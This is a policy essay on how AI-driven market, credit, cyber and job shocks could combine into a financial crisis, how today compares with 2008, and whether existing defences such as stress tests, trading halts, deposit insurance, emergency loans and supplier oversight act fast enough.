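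These shocks would arrive at different speeds. Investors can sell software shares on the day an AI model is released. Attackers may have to wait months for a freely available model with similar abilities, and employers may take years to reorganise. The delays give banks and governments time to react, but the later shocks would hit lenders that had already lost money on the earlier ones.

Other shocks partly offset each other, as a comparison of the two opposite surprises shows.

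| | After a capability jump | After AI disappoints investors |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' shares | Probably rise at first | Fall |
| Loans to software companies | Lose value | Safer from AI, but exposed to a recession |
| Office jobs | More displacement | Less displacement, but ordinary layoffs |
| Long-term interest rates | May rise with expected growth | May fall as companies borrow less |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers gain new abilities | Attackers keep the models they have |

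It would be wrong to add the losses from the worst bust to those from the worst displacement, because AI can't replace most workers if it can't do much useful work. A bust that stopped companies building data centres might even let governments borrow more cheaply, if AI investment has helped to push up interest rates, as the Bank of England and the CFR podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* suggest.

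But as in the dot-com boom, the technology can succeed while the companies that paid for it lose money. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation with Furman and the economist Jared Bernstein, Furman points out that customers can easily switch between AI models, and that older models are good enough for most purposes. If competition cut the price of AI by 90%, AI companies would need ten times as much usage to earn the same revenue, and employers would have a stronger reason to replace staff with it. Data-centre operators and displaced workers could then default at the same time.

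An AI bust could also worsen problems unrelated to AI. The ECB believes that optimism about AI has partly offset the damage from this year's energy shock. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, described the world economy as "standing on one leg, on the AI leg" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*).

### The Bank of England's warning

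In November the Bank of England judged that the risk of several vulnerabilities causing trouble at once had grown. It had given a similar warning in July, when it emphasised rising leverage in share markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). By November its main reasons were the links that AI financing creates across the global financial system, and higher interest rates and living costs. Higher rates and living costs leave some households with less to spare and make government debts harder to sustain. Heavily indebted governments can also do less to help in another shock.

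The Bank gives no probability, so the risk could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%. In autumn 2026, AI shares fell while energy prices and bond yields were high, which was a mild test of how shocks combine. Little of the trouble spread between markets.

### How does today compare with 2007?

Furman compared the US financial system in late 2026 with its condition before and during the 2008 crisis.

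| | Around the 2008 crisis | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Household debt | 98% of GDP at its peak | 66% of GDP |
| Share of income that goes on debt payments | 16% | 11% |
| Leverage of firms holding risky loans | 30 to 40 or more | about 2 at many private credit funds |
| Value of US shares | lower than now | 286% of GDP |
| Business debt and uninsured deposits | lower than now | higher |

Large banks now hold about 13% capital, which Furman considers far better than in 2007. He argues that AI investors' losses probably wouldn't spread as losses did in 2008, though he doesn't predict that AI will pay off for them soon.

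In 2006 many people thought houses were too expensive, but few worried about the top-rated securities that banks had built from mortgages. Firms used these securities as collateral for overnight loans. Furman thinks that without them the fall in house prices would have caused "a nasty reduction in housing investment but not a financial crisis". He thinks the AI build-out is more like the homebuilding than the securities.

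Overnight borrowing was dangerous because lenders could change their terms every day. Suppose a firm held securities worth 100, funded with 3 of its own money and 97 of overnight loans. If lenders decided the next morning to lend only 90% of the securities' value, the firm's 3 could support only 30 of securities, so it had to sell 70 even if prices hadn't fallen. A private credit fund with longer-term debt can't lose its funding overnight in this way.

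The direct effect on jobs also looks small. Furman estimated that the AI boom had lowered US unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. A bust would raise it by roughly the same amount, but faster.

Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, calculates that households would lose about $10 trillion if share prices fell from 40 times earnings to 30. He estimates that each dollar lost on shares reduces annual spending by 2 cents. At that rate, consumer spending would fall by about $200 billion a year. The loss of 2006–09 was about twice as large relative to the economy, and half of it was in housing, where each dollar lost reduces spending two or three times as much. On these figures, the earlier crash reduced spending by the equivalent of $600 billion to $800 billion a year. The 45% fall in share prices in the Bank of England's scenario would reduce spending by about $360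 billion a year, or more if households owned more than the $40 trillion of shares that Bivens assumes.

### Different deals, same customer

The main reply to Furman is that AI loans are less separate than they look. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) describes the problem as "Different deals, same customer." A lender with loans to ten data centres hasn't spread its risk if all ten have the same tenant. If a hyperscaler cut its spending, its chip suppliers, the owners of its buildings and the firms that lent to them could all lose money at once. Low leverage at each fund wouldn't protect a bank that had lent to all the funds.

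Lenders may also know too little about their borrowers. *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the BIS compared the possible damage to credit markets with that of 2008 and was worried about poorly disclosed pledging of assets. If a company has already pledged its chips to one lender, another may discover only after a default that nothing is left to claim. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, argues that opaque financing and the economy's reliance on AI investment could make a crash look more like 2008 than the dot-com bust.

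The situation is also changing quickly. Bernstein says he wasn't yet worried about heavy borrowing when he first wrote about an AI bubble in October 2025. Furman accepts that the risks are growing as companies pay for more of the build-out with debt.

To repeat 2008, the AI boom would need an asset like the mortgage securities, which investors treated as almost as safe as cash and financed with money that lenders could withdraw overnight. Debt backed by the hyperscalers' promises is the closest candidate, but much of the money for AI comes from pension funds and insurers, which don't face overnight withdrawals. Furman therefore has the better case about an AI bust on its own.

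His case is weaker if several shocks combine. The measures that are worse than in 2007 would make different AI shocks more damaging. High share values leave more to lose in a bust, high business debt makes it more dangerous if AI ruins established companies, and uninsured deposits are the most likely to be withdrawn in a run. Low debt payments also protect households less if people lose their jobs.

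### From a recession to a civilisational catastrophe

The economy eventually recovered from the 2008 financial crisis, so even a repeat would be far from a civilisational catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: everyone dies; people survive but lose for good the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation; or people lose for good any meaningful influence over civilisation's future, perhaps while living comfortably. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that severe disruption alone doesn't establish any of these.

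An economic crisis would have to cause much more than lost income to become a catastrophe. It might cut off essential supplies for years, leave governments unable to pay for basic services, or lead to political breakdown or war. Society would then have to fail to recover.

A financial crisis leaves farms, power stations and water pipes intact. It interrupts supplies only if the people who run them can't get paid or buy fuel and parts, and emergency loans can fix that, as they did for American hospitals in 2024. A lasting loss requires damage that prevents its own repair. For example, phone networks need electricity, and repair crews need phones to coordinate power grid repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models in which linked networks are more fragile than each would be alone. They add that applying these models to real infrastructure requires evidence about its connections and backups.

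Governments could run out of money if they had to rescue banks and pay more benefits while tax revenue fell. If investors refused to lend, a government would have to cut spending, default or have its central bank create money, at the risk of high inflation. All of these do harm, but states usually survive them, as eight American states did when they defaulted after the canal boom.

### Politics after financial crises

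The best evidence on any of these steps is about politics. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 parliamentary elections and 103 systemic banking crises in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014, though its data on extremist parties begin in 1919. On average, far-right parties won about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Adjusted for growth and inflation, the far right's share rose by about 30% (for example, from 10% to 13%) in the five years after the start of a recession with a banking crisis.

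They also compared the years after crises with all other years. The table gives the differences in vote share, in percentage points. Results with an asterisk are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| | 1919–2014 | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far right | +4.9 | +4.5* | +3.8 |
| Far left | −1.2* | −0.2* | +0.4* |

The rise in the far-right vote between the wars came largely from Italy and Germany. In Germany, the Nazis' share grew from 18.3% in 1930 to over 40% in March 1933. After the Second World War, the increases were smaller but occurred in more countries. In Sweden, right-wing populists won less than 1% of the vote in 1988 and 6.8% in 1991, after a banking crisis.

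Governing also becomes harder. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary of the study, reports that street protests more than double and anti-government demonstrations almost triple. Since the Second World War, governing majorities have tended to shrink after crises. Most of these effects disappear within ten years.

Ordinary recessions have little or no such effect, and even very deep slumps have a much smaller effect if there is no banking crisis. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may see a banking crisis as an inexcusable failure and resent the bailouts.

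If this pattern holds, an AI bust that ruins shareholders but not banks would have little effect on politics. The pattern might not apply to mass job displacement, even if banks stayed healthy, because the data contain no slump in which companies replaced large numbers of professionals with machines, and voters might find that inexcusable too. The study measures votes and protests, not state collapse. It supports the claim that a banking crisis makes countries harder to govern just when they may face another emergency, but most democracies have survived such crises.

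The step from economic crisis to war has the least evidence. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power six years before the Second World War, but one case can't show how often an economic crisis leads to war. Even that war, which killed tens of millions of people, didn't end civilisation.

The overall probability depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a severe crisis has a 20% chance, and four further steps would have to follow it, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of the whole sequence is then 1 in 50,000. If each further step has a 30% chance instead, it is about 1 in 600.

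### What the catastrophic-risk literature adds

Sienicki and Sienicki express the risk of a permanent outcome as

*P*(permanent outcome) = *P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(permanent outcome without a catastrophe),

where *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if a civilisation-scale catastrophe happens. They don't estimate any of these numbers. They also point out that no period without recovery, however long, proves that recovery is impossible.

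This framework helps find the gaps in an argument. Failures that spread through a shared supplier are well documented. Finance, power and communications could plausibly fail together and block one another's repair, but this is an extrapolation. The claim that people would never recover is speculation, and a banking crisis provides little evidence for it.

The last term in the formula covers a much slower danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a jump in AI capabilities or an acute crisis. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, companies would need people less, and a government funded by taxes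 on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

In the milder version, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from widespread use of AI to displaced workers who can't afford to live. Both accounts depend on governments failing to share the gains.

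The crux is whether people can keep political power after they lose economic power. Pensioners are partial evidence that they can, because they do little paid work yet have considerable influence in many democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these pensioners live in states where most people still work and pay taxes, so their influence doesn't show what would happen once hardly anyone did. There is no clear historical test, since no large economy has ever run without human labour.

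Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this theory includes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. He makes the same criticism of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which economic destabilisation and several other harms from AI gradually weaken society until it collapses. He thinks people may fight over AI before it is powerful enough to displace them, because they act on what they expect. This is plausible, but his evidence is mostly historical analogy, and he doesn't show that the opposition would succeed.

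An abrupt economic crisis could help or hinder gradual disempowerment. Mass layoffs would make the loss of economic power obvious and give people a reason to organise while employers and governments still needed many of them. But a government short of money might come to depend on a few AI companies for revenue, and would then find it harder to restrain them.

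## Which defences exist, and are they fast enough?

Governments and central banks built most defences against financial crises before today's AI, to deal with recessions, bank runs and computer failures. AI could cause any of these. The main doubt is whether the defences would work before the damage spreads, because some need a new law or a weekend of meetings first.

| Shock | Time it needs to do serious damage | Main defence | Time the defence needs |
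|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | Months to years | Bank capital | None, but rebuilding it takes years |
| Market crash | Seconds to days | Trading halts | None |
| Bank run | Minutes to days | Deposit insurance and central bank loans | Insurance works in advance, loans take hours or longer |
| Outage | Minutes to hours | Backup systems | Minutes to weeks |
| Job losses | Months to years | Unemployment benefits | Weeks, or months if the government needs a new law |

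### Bank capital and stress tests

Capital works immediately because the bank already has it when a loss arrives. Supervisors use stress tests to check that there is enough.

In June the Federal Reserve (2026) published the results of its yearly stress test, in which 32 large banks lose nearly $708 billion in a hypothetical recession. Their combined capital falls from 12.8% to 11.2% of their assets, with riskier assets given more weight. Every bank stays above the legal minimum of 4.5%. Loans account for $625 billion of the losses, and credit cards alone for nearly a third of the total, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*.

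Capital falls so little because the banks keep earning money during the nine quarters of the test. For example, a bank that starts with capital of 12.8%, loses 6 points and earns 4.4 ends up with 11.2%. If it lost all 6 points in the first month, its capital would drop to 6.8%. The bank would still be solvent, but US rules limit dividends and bonuses when capital is below 7%, or below a higher threshold for many banks, so it would probably lend less.

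Banks' capital fell less than in any of the previous six stress tests, partly because banks had recently earned more interest and the Federal Reserve's models project those higher earnings into the simulated recession. Much of the recent growth in lending was in credit cards and business loans, and banks would lose money on these if AI put cardholders out of work or ruined companies.

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* covers an AI bust well. Share prices fall 58% in three quarters, house prices fall 30%, and unemployment reaches 10%. In the Bank of England's AI scenario, share prices fall 45% over six quarters. But the Federal Reserve's test models an ordinary recession, so it leaves out several other AI shocks.

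| In the Federal Reserve's scenario | AI shock that it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury yields fall from 4.1% to 2.3% | Yields rise because of fast growth or fears about government debt |
| Output falls while unemployment rises | Output grows while people lose their jobs |
| Output returns to its earlier level | Some occupations never recover |
| Banks lose money but keep their depositors and computer systems | Bank runs and cyberattacks |

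In the scenario, the ten-year yield falls, which raises the price of a ten-year zero-coupon bond by 19% and helps banks that own such bonds. If the yield rose to 7% instead, the price would fall by 24%.

The gap in the second row is harder to fix because it comes from the model. The Federal Reserve chooses a path for unemployment, and its model calculates output from that path using the past relationship between the two. The model therefore can't produce a year in which companies replace millions of workers and still sell more.

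The Federal Reserve uses a standard recession to make its stress tests more predictable from year to year, although this approach "deemphasizes salient risks" in each scenario (Federal Reserve, *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes*, 2026). Predictable tests help banks plan how much capital they need, but a bank that expects yields to fall in the test has less reason to prepare for a rise.

The Federal Reserve could examine AI shocks separately without changing the main test. It did this in 2025 with private credit, which it left out of the main test, according to Fortune (2025). The separate analysis found large banks "generally well-positioned" to bear private credit losses. Such analyses don't change how much capital a bank must hold. For now, the main test doesn't either, because the Federal Reserve has frozen test-based capital requirements until 2027 while it revises its models.

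### Capital that regulators can release

Capital helps the economy only if banks are willing to use it. Suppose a bank must have capital of 12 and has 12.5. If it loses 2, it falls below the requirement and may cut lending to get back above it. If the regulator lowers the requirement to 10, the bank can keep lending.

In its July report, the Bank of England kept its countercyclical capital buffer at 2% of risk-weighted assets. The Bank can release this buffer quickly, as it did in March 2020, when it cut the rate from 1% to zero with immediate effect. But a regulator can release a buffer only once before banks have to rebuild it, so it suits a short recession better than years of displacement. The US Federal Reserve has the same power but has kept its version at zero, so it has nothing to release.

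In November the Bank of England kept its benchmark for major banks' capital at 13% and planned to lower some of the floors beneath it, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Lower floors don't necessarily weaken banks. A bank with capital of 13 can lose 3 before it breaks the rules if the floor is 10, and 4 if the floor is 9. But the extra protection disappears if the bank pays the difference to its shareholders.

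### A possible AI exercise in Britain

A system-wide exercise could cover more of the AI shocks than a bank stress test, because it also includes funds and insurers. The Bank of England is considering AI as a subject for its next exercise, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal. One of them said the Bank had made no decision, and another said it was also considering other subjects.

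The current exercise, on private markets, assumes that AI development slows down. An exercise in which AI improves quickly would be more informative, since it could combine defaults by software companies, lost pay and higher bond yields. But the Bank launched the current exercise in December 2025 and won't finish it until 2027. At that pace, results from a new exercise would arrive in 2028 or later and would describe firms' reactions to the AI of a year or two earlier.

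### Trading halts

If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. Since the flash crash of 2010, exchanges have also paused trading in individual shares whose prices move too far within minutes.

A trading halt is fast enough for any AI agent because the exchange's own computers impose it. It gives people time to check whether news is true and lets buyers return. But it doesn't help a fund that owes money that afternoon. If the fund can't sell shares, it may sell government bonds instead and spread the trouble to that market.

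Halts can also encourage selling, because investors who fear that they won't be able to sell later may hurry to sell now. Research cited by Cecchetti and colleagues found that prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with thresholds of 5% and 7%. The market reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the government then suspended the system. AI agents could work out the advantage of selling early faster than people can.

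Cecchetti and colleagues want authorities to use halts in more markets and more often, probably with the help of AI. They warn that badly designed halts could push trading to other countries. There is a good case for extending halts to markets where AI agents trade heavily, but the Chinese episode suggests thresholds need to be far enough from ordinary price movements. Halts also don't help with loans that rarely trade.

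### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance works before a run starts. The United States covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and the European Union covers €100,000. These limits protect nearly all households but only a small part of a large company's cash.

AI agents could make deposit insurance limits matter less. A company with $25 million could have an agent spread the money over 100 US banks so that all of it is insured. The company would then have no need to join a bank run, but it would also have no reason to monitor what the banks do with its money, and the insurance fund would bear more of the losses if they failed.

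Governments can also raise the deposit insurance limit during a crisis. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, and US authorities had the weekend to decide before guaranteeing all its deposits on Sunday. If AI agents emptied several banks on a Tuesday morning, a guarantee would come too late for those banks, although it might still protect others.

### Emergency loans

A central bank can create money instantly, but it needs collateral (assets it can keep if the borrower doesn't repay) before lending it, and checking and transferring collateral takes time. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged only about $5 billion of assets to the Federal Reserve before its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It owned many more bonds but couldn't transfer them to the Fed in time.

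Banks can solve most of this problem by pledging assets in advance. Suppose a bank has $50 billion of uninsured deposits and $10 billion in cash. It pledges loans worth $50 billion, and the central bank agrees to lend 80% of their value, or $40 billion. If all the uninsured depositors leave, the bank can pay them without selling anything. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed requiring banks to do this for all deposits and other debts that creditors can call in at short notice. Pledging in advance is still optional in most countries.

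Danielsson and Uthemann, who argued that AI could make crises faster, propose going further. A central bank would announce in advance that it will lend automatically when markets reach a certain level of stress, without waiting for officials to meet. Such a promise could prevent a panic as well as stop one. In the earlier example, where selling costs 5 and staying either gains 2 or loses 30, the investor sells if the chance that others will sell is above 22%. If automatic loans limited the loss of 30 to 10, the investor would stay unless

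2 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* < −5,

that is, unless the chance *p* was above 58%. Agents that understood the promise would need much worse news before they sold.

Automatic lending may lead investors to borrow more, because they know that help will come. An agent that knows the trigger might profit by pushing prices towards it. The central bank would also have no time to find out whether a borrower was merely short of cash. If the borrower had lost its capital because AI had ruined the companies it lent to, a loan wouldn't fix the problem.

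No major central bank has adopted automatic lending of this kind, but some existing arrangements are similar. Banks and bond dealers can borrow from the Federal Reserve against government bonds every working day at a published rate. In January 2025 the Bank of England began taking applications for a facility that lends to insurers and pension funds, but only if the Bank decides to open it when the government bond market is in trouble. Cecchetti and colleagues ask central banks to consider whether they could lend quickly enough to a wider range of firms, perhaps using AI to manage the loans.

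### Oversight of shared suppliers

Emergency loans can't restart a bank's computers, and a bank that rents computing from Amazon can't repair Amazon's systems. British law has therefore allowed the Treasury since 2023 to designate critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury first used this power in July 2026, when it designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight began on July 13 (Stanciuc, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, 2026). In November it designated five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

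The Bank of England, its bank supervision arm and the FCA jointly supervise the nine companies. They can demand information, order tests and tell a supplier to fix a weakness. They can also restrict a supplier from serving financial firms, but they could hardly use this power against Amazon, because cutting off its customers would cause the kind of outage the rules are meant to prevent.

Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and having a plan in case one fails, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The trade body UK Finance adds that designation isn't "the boundary of what matters", because the Bank of England also expects other important technology suppliers to be resilient. That expectation is sensible, but the regulators have no direct power over a small, undesignated software company whose program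 is essential to 20 banks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and EU supervisors named 19 critical suppliers that November. The supervisors can inspect a supplier and fine it up to 1% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate, for at most six months, or about half a percent of its annual turnover in total. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the act covers only these suppliers' cloud services and is meant to keep them running, but doesn't address the systemic risks the suppliers create. For example, an AI model that is always available can still give many funds the same bad advice.

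Much of the British testing has not happened yet. The table draws on Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) and Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

| British measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the first four cloud companies | In use since July |
| Charging suppliers for the cost of oversight | Consultation until January 19, 2027 |
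| Industry rehearsal of a global cloud company's outage | Held in October |
| Rehearsal for authorities of several AI-related incidents at once | Scheduled for December |
| Stress test with a frontier AI scenario | Planned for 2027 |
| New guidance on cyber risk | Consultation until February 26, 2027 |

The guidance explains existing rules without adding new ones. The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. In this programme, security experts attack a financial firm's real systems with its permission. CBEST is probably the most useful of the tests, because a rehearsal on paper can't reveal weaknesses such as a password that was never changed. The stress test will examine how the whole sector restores its services.

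The timetable looks slow compared with the progress of AI. AI models took about eight months to go from breaking into a weakly defended test network to breaking into a hardened one. If the scenario for the 2027 stress test is written early in the year, it may be out of date by the time firms answer.

### Backups and recovery

A backup system can take over from a failed one in minutes if it is already running and doesn't share the fault. Restoring lost data takes much longer. A bank that can restore 5 terabytes an hour needs more than four days to restore 500 terabytes. After a cyberattack, it also needs time to find out how the attackers got in, or it may restore the same weakness along with the data.

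Backups also don't include whatever happened after the last copy. If a bank copies its accounts at midnight and an attacker destroys them at 4 p.m., it has to reconstruct 16 hours of payments from other banks' records. If the attacker has been changing balances unnoticed for three weeks, the copies made in that time are wrong too.

Recovery plans need practical tests. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that had damaged their main databases, and had 28 of them carry out an actual recovery. It concluded that banks had plans but needed to improve them. The exercise is decent evidence that large euro area banks take the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that they could all recover in the same week, when they would be competing for the same security experts and suppliers.

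### Unemployment benefits and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance is one of the faster forms of support because it starts without a new law. Most US states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. That suits a worker laid off in a recession when employers soon start hiring again, but not a programmer whose occupation is shrinking permanently. The insurance also doesn't help graduates who haven't found a first job, and AI's effects on employment have so far been most visible in weaker hiring.

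Wage insurance helps people who find a new job that pays less. From 2002 the United States ran a small programme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, found that workers just old enough to qualify returned to work sooner than those slightly too young, and that the programme probably paid for itself.

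This is good evidence that wage insurance encourages people to accept new jobs. But the programme was small, and it stopped taking new groups of workers in 2022. Its limits would also exclude many of the people whose mortgages worry lenders most. For example, a lawyer whose pay fell from $150,000 to $75,000 would get nothing. Covering half that loss would cost $37,500 a year.

A government can also send money to everyone. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed direct payments that start automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous year. The payments would start quickly in an ordinary recession. But if AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points a year for five years, the rate would be 2 points higher and the payments would never start.

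### The test of 2020

The largest recent test of income support came when the pandemic closed much of the US economy. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.7% in April, according to the first official figures. Congress passed its main relief law on March 27. The law added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July, extended eligibility to self-employed people, and gave most adults $1,200. The first direct payments arrived in mid-April, but many unemployed people waited weeks or months for benefits because state offices couldn't process claims fast enough.

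The law also let borrowers with government-backed mortgages stop paying for up to a year, and it suspended payments on most student loans. Many banks offered similar relief on other loans. Borrowers entered these arrangements, known as forbearance, on loans worth more than $2 trillion, according to *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021).

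The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that the share of household debt with overdue payments fell from 4.6% in March 2020 to 3.2% in December. The drop overstates how well people coped, because lenders reported most loans in forbearance as up to date. But repayment of credit card debt also improved, and relatively few cardholders were in forbearance, so the extra income must have helped.

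The 2020 case is strong evidence that mass unemployment needn't cause mass default if the government replaces enough income within weeks. It is weaker evidence about displacement by AI, mainly because the job losses were brief. In April 2020, 78% of unemployed Americans said their layoff was temporary, and by December the unemployment rate had fallen to 6.7%.

Acting quickly also made the support imprecise. Congress chose a flat $600 because many states' old computers couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's pay. Ganong, Noel and Vavra calculated that 76% of workers who qualified for regular benefits could receive more than they had earned. High earners generally could not, because the state benefits described earlier were capped.

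| Weekly pay before | State benefit | With the extra $600 | Share of pay replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | $450 | $1,050 | 117% |
| $3,000 | $600 | $1,200 | 40% |

If AI displaced mostly well-paid workers, the same programme would spend a lot of money and still leave many of them unable to pay their mortgages.

### Why a permanent shock is harder

Congress committed about $4.6 trillion in six pandemic laws, more than a fifth of a year's GDP, although that included health care and aid to businesses. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion of the unemployment benefits alone.

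A smaller programme could cost as much if it never ended. Suppose AI displaces five million people who earned $150,000 each, which is about enough to reduce US consumer spending by 2%. Replacing 60% of their pay would cost $450 billion a year, or 1.4% of GDP. After ten years the total would be $4.5 trillion.

Borrowing has become more expensive too. The US government could borrow for 30 years at an average of about 1.6% in 2020, and at 5.3% in late November 2026. Interest on each $450 billion would be about $24 billion a year instead of $7 billion. If AI had raised output, the government could pay for the programme by taxing the companies that gained. But Congress would need to pass that tax, and in 2020 it borrowed and so avoided the argument over who should pay.

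If AI produces as much as the workers it displaces did, replacing their lost spending is less likely to push prices up than pandemic support was. Pandemic support kept up people's spending while factories and restaurants were producing less, which contributed to the inflation that followed.

Forbearance is the measure least suited to a lasting shock. The couple with a monthly mortgage payment of $2,400 would owe another $28,800 after a year without paying. They can add this to the end of the loan if the lost job comes back. Otherwise, they have a larger debt and a smaller income, and the lender has spent a year reporting a bad loan as a good one. Temporary relief would still be useful if it gave people time to sell their homes gradually, because a rush of sales would push house prices down.

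### The European advisers' proposals

In December 2025 Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, made the most complete official recommendations on AI and systemic risk so far. They conclude that existing tools are "likely sufficient" if authorities adjust them. Besides their ideas on trading halts and central bank loans, they propose adjusting banks' capital requirements for more frequent cyberattacks and their cash requirements for faster runs. A bank that used AI carelessly might have to hold extra capital.

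The proposals are sensible but contain no numbers, so a regulator can't tell from them whether a bank needs enough cash for one day of withdrawals or five. Changing capital rules is also slow. Governments agreed on the latest international standards in 2017, but Britain won't start applying them until January 2027. Cecchetti and colleagues based their conclusion on AI as it was in autumn 2025 and warned that later advances might require an entirely new approach. AI advanced in hacking and autonomous work in 2026, which makes that warning more important than their conclusion.

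They also want financial products to carry labels showing when and how they use AI. A label might help a customer question automated advice, but it would do little about systemic risk. Most British financial firms already use AI, so a label disclosing this reveals almost nothing. Regulators would learn more from a confidential list of which model each firm uses for which decisions.

Another proposal would make AI companies lose money if their products cause harm, which would encourage them to test more carefully. But Cecchetti and colleagues accept that this requires clear law on who is responsible for an AI system's actions. Most AI companies are also outside the EU, and EU financial authorities have no power to regulate them. If a widely used model caused losses of $500 billion, its developer could pay only a small part of them.

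Their strongest proposal may be to give supervisors enough staff and computing power. They describe an "arms race" with the private sector and recommend that supervisors build their own AI systems and share the cost across countries. Otherwise, supervisors might have to rely on firms' descriptions of models that the firms themselves don't fully understand.

### Risks that arise between firms

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, opened a consultation on 12 sound practices for using AI. It can't make binding rules. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow, under the first four practices a firm's board would supervise its use of AI, set clear responsibilities, manage the risks and keep learning. Under the next six, the firm would assess the risks of each use of AI, choose a suitable model, check the data, understand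 the model's answers, test it and have people oversee it.

These practices would help prevent accidents like the one at Knight Capital. The main objection is that they address firms one by one, while some of the worst dangers arise from how firms interact.

Suppose the 100 funds in the earlier example follow all 12 practices, and all choose the same model because it makes the fewest mistakes. Each fund can truthfully tell its board that a 5% risk of a mistaken sale is acceptable, but none can see from its own tests that all 100 would sell together. A fund that chose a slightly worse model would make the market safer for everyone, but it alone would bear the cost of the extra mistakes.

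A bank that tests only its own agent can't learn how that agent will react to other firms' agents. Only an authority that can see many firms at once can test those interactions. The ECB makes a similar argument about non-banks, calling for rules that account for how their behaviour affects whole markets in times of stress.

The practices could still help despite this objection. Few British firms understand their suppliers' systems in depth, and regulators can't map shared dependence on a model if firms don't know what they use. Firms that followed the practices would have better records to hand over. But somebody with the power to act would still have to collect the records and look for models that too many firms share. The three British regulators now have some of that power over nine suppliers, but no rule yet limits how many financial firms can rely on one AI model.
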